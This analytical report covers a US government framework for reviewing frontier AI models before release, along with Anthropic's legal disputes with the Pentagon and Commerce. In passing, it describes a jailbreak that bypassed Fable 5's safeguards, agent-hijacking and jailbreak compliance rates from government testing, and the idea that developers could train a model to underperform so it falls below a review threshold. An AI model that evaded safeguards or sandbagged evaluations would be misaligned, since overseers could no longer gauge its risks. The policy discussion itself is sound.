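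The public gets Larch 58 days after the government's window opens and 100 days after the company first asked, without anyone having broken the 30-day limit.

If Larch had scored just below the threshold, the company could have released it without any window. The release would have looked the same to an outsider if the company had never asked whether Larch was covered, or had learned that it was and declined to submit it. A release without an announced review is therefore no evidence about how dangerous the model is.

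The closest real case is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI previewed after the order but before agencies finished the framework. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities. At their request, it began the preview on June 26 with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day. Most of these steps are public because OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to describe them. According to the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited launch "bad news", so the company did not present it as its own preference.

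### Who saw the framework before the briefing

The order tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". Reports conflict on how far they did.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft before the August 1 deadline. But Semafor reported on the morning of the August 4 briefing that these companies and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework. Both reports could be right. A company might have commented on an early draft in July without seeing the finished text, or a few of its employees might have seen a draft that Semafor's sources had not.

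Reporters also disagreed about whether the text was final. A White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported official confirmation. The Information reported that companies would review the "completed version". But SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), citing The Information, called it a draft, as did Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), published after the meeting. The official statement is the best evidence that the agencies had finished, but if the administration had missed its own deadline, it would have had a reason not to admit it.

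The official's statement was about the framework and did not settle whether the NSA had also finished the benchmark, which was due the same day. Without a working benchmark, officials could receive a model but not properly determine whether it was covered.

The Office of the National Cyber Director hosted the August 4 briefing, which was for staff rather than chief executives. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft took part. Forlini's sources also mentioned various smaller companies, but Nolan heard that only a handful were present when officials discussed the framework. Axios wrote of "meetings" in the plural, so some companies may have attended one session and not another.

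Nolan reported that the companies agreed to the proposed arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House announced no agreements afterward. Both reports could be true if the companies accepted the plan in principle but signed nothing.

Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later in August to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies that were not in the meeting worried that firms without a briefing might not opt in, because they wouldn't know what they were agreeing to.

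### The framework's reported contents

Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, gives the fullest account. According to its sources, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

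This definition doesn't match the order very well. The order's only test is a score for cyber capabilities, whereas a "national security risk" could also include help with biological weapons, and "state-of-the-art" depends on what other companies have released. Officials may intend the classified threshold to make the definition precise, or they may have added conditions to that threshold, and a company with the second-best model in the country would need to know which.

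De Mooy suggests that officials could keep the detailed tests classified and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so developers would know whether to expect a review. A computing threshold would be easy to check but would miss an efficient model trained specifically for hacking. A public capability test would more directly measure what officials care about, but companies could train their models to do well or badly on it.

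The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Axios' sources, it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish the weights of some of the models that worry Washington most, and Nolan observed that the exclusion leaves these models outside the process. A voluntary American review would have had little influence on those companies anyway, so the exclusion matters more for American ones. A company can't withdraw published weights if someone later finds a danger, so a review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

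American developers of open models disagreed about whether the exclusion helps them. It lets them avoid a possible delay, but some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Some didn't know whether they could submit an open model voluntarily.

During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. "Employees would be limited from accessing models," Axios wrote, without specifying whose employees. Nolan read this to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model during the review. If he is right, the framework would affect internal use, which most earlier arrangements did not cover, and would burden a company whose engineers rely on their newest model to write code. If the limit applies only to officials, it is an ordinary security measure.

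Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then see something similar to the finished product and not waste time on problems the company was about to fix. But the company would have less time to fix whatever the testers found. A review that late would also do little to prevent accidents during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face breach.

Officials from several agencies would conduct the review together. Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, and Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. CAISI may therefore do much of the practical work, but it is unclear from these accounts how the agencies divide it.

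Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. American allies use systems from many of the same banks and cloud companies, so they have an interest in early access.

### Signs of use since August

By early December 2026, no company appeared to have publicly named a model it had submitted under the framework, and the White House had not published a list or count of reviews. Companies may have used the framework without saying so, although nondisclosure requirements would not normally stop them from mentioning that a review took place. OpenAI was open about its dealings with officials over GPT-5.6.

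GPT-6 Astra would have been an obvious candidate for review. OpenAI released it on September 3, and its safety overview named no government tester. A 30-day review that began on the day of the briefing could have ended on the release date, but that would have left no time for a partner phase. The matching dates are weak evidence by themselves that a review took place.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the text, or whether a participating company could still share its model with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The last question could decide whether a company that also works with British testers joins.

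Later announcements concerned other projects. In November the White House pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). On December 3, officials met six of the leading companies to set dates for carrying out the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They announced dates for audits and controls inside the companies, but not for government reviews of new models.

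## How voluntary are these arrangements?

The June order does not require companies to submit models. But the government that invites submissions is also a large customer for AI, controls exports and has emergency powers that Congress created for wartime. Since 2023, officials have used or threatened to use each of these forms of leverage against AI developers, and in 2026 they twice acted against Anthropic.

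### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the only federal requirement so far to report a frontier model's safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law best known for letting the president make factories fill military orders first. Section 705 of the act also lets officials collect information from businesses, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey defense suppliers. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

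The duty applied to companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about four months to reach the higher threshold. As far as outsiders could estimate, no model on the market had used that much computing when Biden signed the order.

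A company above the threshold had to tell Commerce about its training plans, who held the weights, how it protected them and how the model had done in red-team tests. It did not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. In January 2024, the White House announced that Commerce had started using the power.

A draft rule of September 2024 would have required companies to notify Commerce every quarter if they were training such a model or planned to within six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report too. Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies were above its thresholds. The public would have learned little from the answers, because the act forbids officials to publish what a company submits in confidence unless the president finds that withholding it harms national defense.

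Critics objected that section 705 exists to help the government administer the act, which is about industry's ability to supply the military. They said it did not authorize permanent monitoring of commercial software that the military had not ordered. Commerce answered that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so it needed to know how many companies could make them and whether the models were reliable. The section's broad wording gives that answer some support. But in June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so Commerce would have had to defend its reading without that deference. No court decided the question, because Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule.

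### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The act came up again on February 24, 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon had been using Claude for a year and wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

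Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law firm Willkie (2026) thought the act could in theory have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

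Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal notices on March 4.

The order also disrupted work outside the Pentagon. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been helping Anthropic recognize dangerous nuclear questions since 2024, told its teams to pause projects that used the company's AI and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. It is unclear whether these orders covered the joint safety work.

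Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which Anthropic could disable or alter during a war. He also objected to the contract limits, to what he described as a demand for an approval role in operations, and to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic responded that it could not see, change or shut down a model once it was on military systems, and that only the contract enforced its limits. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that, by then, the government's only remaining argument specific to Anthropic concerned trust.

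Michael's own emails weaken the memo's case. On March 4, two days after the date on the memo, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials would be unlikely to negotiate like this with a company they believed might sabotage them.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company had to challenge him in two courts.

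| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Claim of retaliation for speech | Accepted | Rejected |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 while the case continued. Her order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers (Lin, 2026). In August she ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the statute did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Anthropic won on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful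 Retaliation*.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation, citing the "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, two of the three judges ruled that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that the company had noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

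On that reasoning, almost any AI supplier could be a risk, because every developer decides what its model refuses to do. On October 13, Anthropic made a similar point in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

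Unless the court changes its ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it. The Pentagon planned to finish removing Claude by September 30, and Anthropic had warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

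The dispute was about how the military may use a model, not whether the government may test one, but it affects any company deciding whether to refuse a request from officials. A customer who doesn't like the terms normally switches suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do that. Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from other companies.

### How Fable 5 went offline

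Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the June order. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld of Reuters that the company had tested the model with the government, which approved its deployment.

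On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials to report that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to find security flaws. At least five other companies also called. On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, officials called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat.

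Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before Anthropic could provide Fable 5 or its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg (2026). In export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, so the restriction applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it turned both models off for everyone, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

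The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have prevented this. David Sacks wrote on X the next day that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that officials acted "reluctantly" after he refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gave another reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

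Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that recalling a model over such a narrow finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the standard to everyone. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one flaw for which Fable had written a working demonstration of an attack. All eight could write one too, including Haiku 4.5, a small and much older Claude model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

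The public evidence favors Anthropic's side of the technical argument, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have formed that opinion only after the shutdown, but if it already thought so on June 12, the case for acting within hours looks weak.

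### What Anthropic agreed to

On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working to ensure the model had "alignment" with American interests.

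Anthropic also made promises. According to Lutnick's letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw, it had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if the company failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

- give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
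- tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work toward a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic presented these promises as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, and much of what it promised resembles its earlier work with CAISI. But the 2023 promises to the White House had no set penalty, whereas Lutnick had just shown what he could do to a company that broke its word. Anthropic therefore made its new promises under pressure, and they were voluntary only in the sense that a legal settlement is.

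### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to privately notify one company that it needs a license. The department often sends these letters to chip exporters that sell to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the power is familiar but has never been used this broadly.

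The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use. Lutnick applied that rule worldwide, including to allies.

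A larger difficulty is that the models never left the country. Customers sent text to American computers and got text back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that customers abroad get access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress at the end of June, would give Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have that power.

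On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked, among other things, whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and argued that "is-informed" letters do not need such a review.

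No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the letter but dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Another company could sue, but the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so the company would probably have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

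### What states require

State laws impose clearer duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as Biden's order. It requires companies with models above that threshold and annual revenue of more than $500 million to publish a safety framework. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Normally every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. No federal arrangement is known to require anything like this.

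The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, might therefore not qualify.

The public cannot get the incident reports or internal-use summaries through California's public records law. It will instead get anonymized annual reports from the office, starting in 2027. Companies may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The White House has not released its framework, even in redacted form.

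New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will also require annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors will examine companies from the inside, which CAISI does only with the companies' permission.

The Trump administration prefers a single national standard. In December 2025, the president directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework, according to Ropes & Gray. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their reporting rules, developers would again have no legal duty to report the incidents those rules cover.

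### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would make cooperation compulsory, but Congress had not passed any of them by early December 2026. The strictest is the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to join an Energy Department testing program before releasing an advanced model, and those that did not could face fines of at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act relies on internal risk management and independent evaluators instead. A narrower Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

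Not all AI companies oppose government compulsion. In its statement on the Fable shutdown, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute granted the power and the process was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

### Is the voluntary review a license?

A license is permission a company must have before it acts, with a penalty for acting without it. The June order expressly states that it creates no such requirement, and it sets no penalty for companies that don't participate.

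Officials have been less clear in person about whether participation is voluntary. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next frontier lab to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer bypassed the order's pathway, and that companies were now aware of this. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

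In an interview four days after the shutdown (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*), Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, called the regime "kind of mandatory". He expected other labs to be asking whether they would inevitably get a letter too, once someone found a flaw in a powerful enough model. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request on June 26. It had just seen a competitor turn down such a request, and that competitor's model, Fable 5, was still offline. In its announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI called the limited launch a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability" while it worked with officials on the framework.

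There is also good evidence that companies cooperate because it helps them. CAISI gives them free testing by experts they cannot hire themselves, and this testing finds flaws before criminals do. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first testing agreements in August 2024, when Biden's reporting duty was still in place. Both companies kept cooperating after Trump revoked it, and some of CAISI's most useful work with them took place in 2025, when they faced no federal reporting duty and no visible threat.

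Companies have also stayed out without obvious punishment. CAISI had not announced an agreement with Meta by May 2026, and Microsoft did not sign the Accord. Neither case is much evidence of how officials would treat a company whose model they consider a cyberweapon, since Kessler's warning concerned the June order's pathway. A company with a modest model can probably decline a review with little consequence, but for a company with a model at the level of Mythos, the review works much like a license, because the company has to expect that officials will restrict a release they have not agreed to.

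These arrangements lack the protections a licensing statute would normally give a company, such as criteria, a deadline, a requirement to give reasons and a route of appeal. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and announced the release date in advance, but this protected the release for only three days.

Suing is a weak defense for AI companies because models go out of date so quickly. Anthropic filed both Pentagon cases on March 9 and waited 171 days for a final judgment in one court and 200 days for a decision in the other. A judge can act before the final ruling, as Lin did after 17 days, but the Washington court refused to. Anthropic got Fable 5 back in 19 days by negotiating with the Commerce Department. A company facing such long court delays may reasonably accept terms that it thinks the government has no legal power to impose.

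By early December 2026, no company had openly declined a review and then released a model at that level, so Kessler's warning remained untested.

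## Why are the test results and the framework withheld, and who objects?

Officials have warned companies of consequences for bypassing the review, but they have not published its rules or results. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. In August, they told companies that the framework would stay private. The administration did not publicly explain either decision.

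### The June instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal reported the first decision on June 9, a week after Trump signed the June order. Its unnamed sources said officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies.

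Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, gave the only official comment. She told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

Security may not have been the only motive. According to the same report, officials were fighting over who should review the most powerful models, and some thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A month earlier, in May, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, Transformer reported.

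### What CAISI's reports looked like

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, dated September 30, 2025, is a good example of what it used to publish. CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some private. The main findings were:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
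- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those on the American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions.
- With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

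A bank choosing a model to read its customers' emails could use the hijacking figure directly.

The report included the American models only for comparison. CAISI last published reports devoted to American models in late 2024, on Sonnet and o1, so it had already kept most of its more than 40 evaluations private. The June instruction therefore interrupted a series of reports mainly about Chinese models.

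Outsiders could also compare the published reports with other data and dispute them. In spring 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that an independent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

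### What CAISI has published since June

CAISI continued to publish some results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, a month after the reported instruction, but it includes a stock market value from July 17, so it came out later than its stated date. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had published GLM-5.2's weights in June, and CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers.

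The report combines results from many tests into one scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solved a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. The report also lists scores for each benchmark, including these:

| Test | Are the tasks public? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
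| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks | Yes | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive: hacking challenges | Yes | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software | Yes | 75.3% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7% | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the cyber scores it published for Mythos Preview were for a version the public could not use. It published them even though Mythos was the model that had alarmed officials in April. If the pause was meant to keep such scores secret, officials did not apply it consistently.

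On July 23, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments on a draft about measuring how much a model helps its users. A November 8 AP story, which ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), goes too far in saying that CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

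Officials have not announced an end to the pause, and CAISI has not published a report devoted to an American model since June. An unannounced exception for Chinese models would explain CAISI's publication record well, since the administration has an interest in reports that show American models ahead.

The reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers capabilities, hijacking and safeguards but has no section on propaganda. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked why in an August 13 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026), he asked Lutnick to justify blocking the assessment reports and removing the documents on testing agreements. He also asked whether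 CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and set a deadline of September 1. NIST still lists "malign foreign influence" among the subjects CAISI is supposed to evaluate.

### The August decision on the framework

On August 4, three unnamed people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to release the framework. Companies heard the same at that day's briefing. The White House declined to comment to Axios and did not answer Semafor's question about why it was withholding the framework.

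The anonymous reports have since proved correct on this point. The framework was still unreleased when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on a letter from two senators on October 6, and it remained unpublished in early December.

The order lets officials decide whether to publish the framework, and they chose not to. Forlini found it unclear whether they withheld it to protect national security, to avoid input from outside researchers, or for some other reason.

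Protect Democracy, a group that litigates against abuses of executive power, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework. In September the government gave it 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out almost everything of substance. The pages still showed that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. The group is continuing the case. The Act lets officials withhold internal deliberations, but that exemption should cover emails and early drafts more readily than the finished framework.

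In early September, Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported. CBS treated this as a review under the framework, but Altman also talked about working with safety institutes in several countries, so he may have meant CAISI's testing. His statement is good evidence that the government examined Astra, but the public doesn't know what the reviewers found. Neither side has to publish the results or disclose that a company took part.

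### The case for secrecy

Officials have not made a detailed public case for secrecy, but there are good arguments for keeping some things private.

One reason for secrecy is that companies can game a threshold they know. Suppose the NSA counted a model as covered once it solved half of a set of hacking tasks. A company whose model solved 52% could avoid the review by training it to fail at one type of task, without making it much less dangerous.

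In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which develops tests with CAISI, argues that governments also need their own benchmarks because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. The GLM-5.2 results are consistent with this. The model trailed Mythos Preview by 14 percentage points on the public software test and by 38 on the private one, PortBench. The gap may be larger on PortBench only because that test is harder, but CAISI also used it to dispute Z.ai's claims about the model's coding ability.

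The danger of helping attackers is more serious. A good biology test may need questions about the hardest steps in making a pathogen, along with the correct answers. Publishing these would reveal part of how to make one. A cyber test has a similar problem if it uses unpatched flaws. ExploitBench avoids this by using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and it gives the model the patch for each one. But such a test can't measure whether a model can find unknown flaws, the ability that worried officials about Mythos.

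Even scores can help criminals a little, by pointing them to a free hacking tool. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out and that it never refused in ten exploit-development tasks. But criminals can download the model and test it themselves, while a hospital's security team may not have time to test every new model.

Companies may also share less if they expect leaks. They submit unreleased models voluntarily, so a company that saw its model's weaknesses reported in the press could submit the next one later or with less documentation. This is a strong reason to keep results confidential before release. After release, the company has less to lose, and officials can still leave trade secrets out of any results they publish.

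These arguments justify secrecy about test questions, unpatched flaws and unreleased models, but they are weaker reasons to withhold the framework. Officials showed it to the leading companies, which have the most reason to game it, so withholding it from everyone else does little to prevent gaming. If the text includes details of the classified benchmark, officials could remove those and publish the rest.

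### The letter of September 9 and the libertarian objection

Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described the signatories as coming from both left and right. Most are consumer, civil liberties or progressive groups, including Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, but the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute also signed.

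In the letter, published by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups accept that officials may need to withhold parts of the framework. But they argue that the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They therefore object to officials' choice not to publish the framework, but could accept a classified benchmark. They also want Congress to see the full framework while it writes its own rules.

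The order creates no legal duty to publish, as officials could point out, but that does not answer the groups' argument, which is about democratic accountability. Officials could also say that they can brief Congress in private. That would help lawmakers but not researchers or smaller companies, who might notice problems that congressional staff miss.

Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, goes further in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He argues that people want models evaluated because they want an independent check on companies' safety claims, and that a secret evaluation can't reassure anyone who isn't involved. People may suspect that a company got approval through political connections, or that officials restricted a model to punish its developer. He accepts secrecy for details that could help a cyberattack, but sees no justification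 for hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.

One reply is that the order isn't mainly meant to reassure the public. If a utility gets a model early and fixes its systems before criminals can attack them, the review has done some good even if the public never hears of it. Unpublished criteria would still make it easier for an official to favor a friendly company, and an honest official would have more trouble proving that a decision was fair.

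Londoño also asks whether a company could still be liable for harm if it made a false safety claim and the government approved the model. The June order doesn't grant immunity, but a company could cite the review in its defense, and the injured person would have trouble challenging a favorable result without knowing what the reviewers had tested.

### Developers and allies who have not seen the framework

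Smaller developers object mainly to who saw the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company can plan its release dates, security staff and negotiations around the rules, while a startup has to guess whether its next model will qualify.

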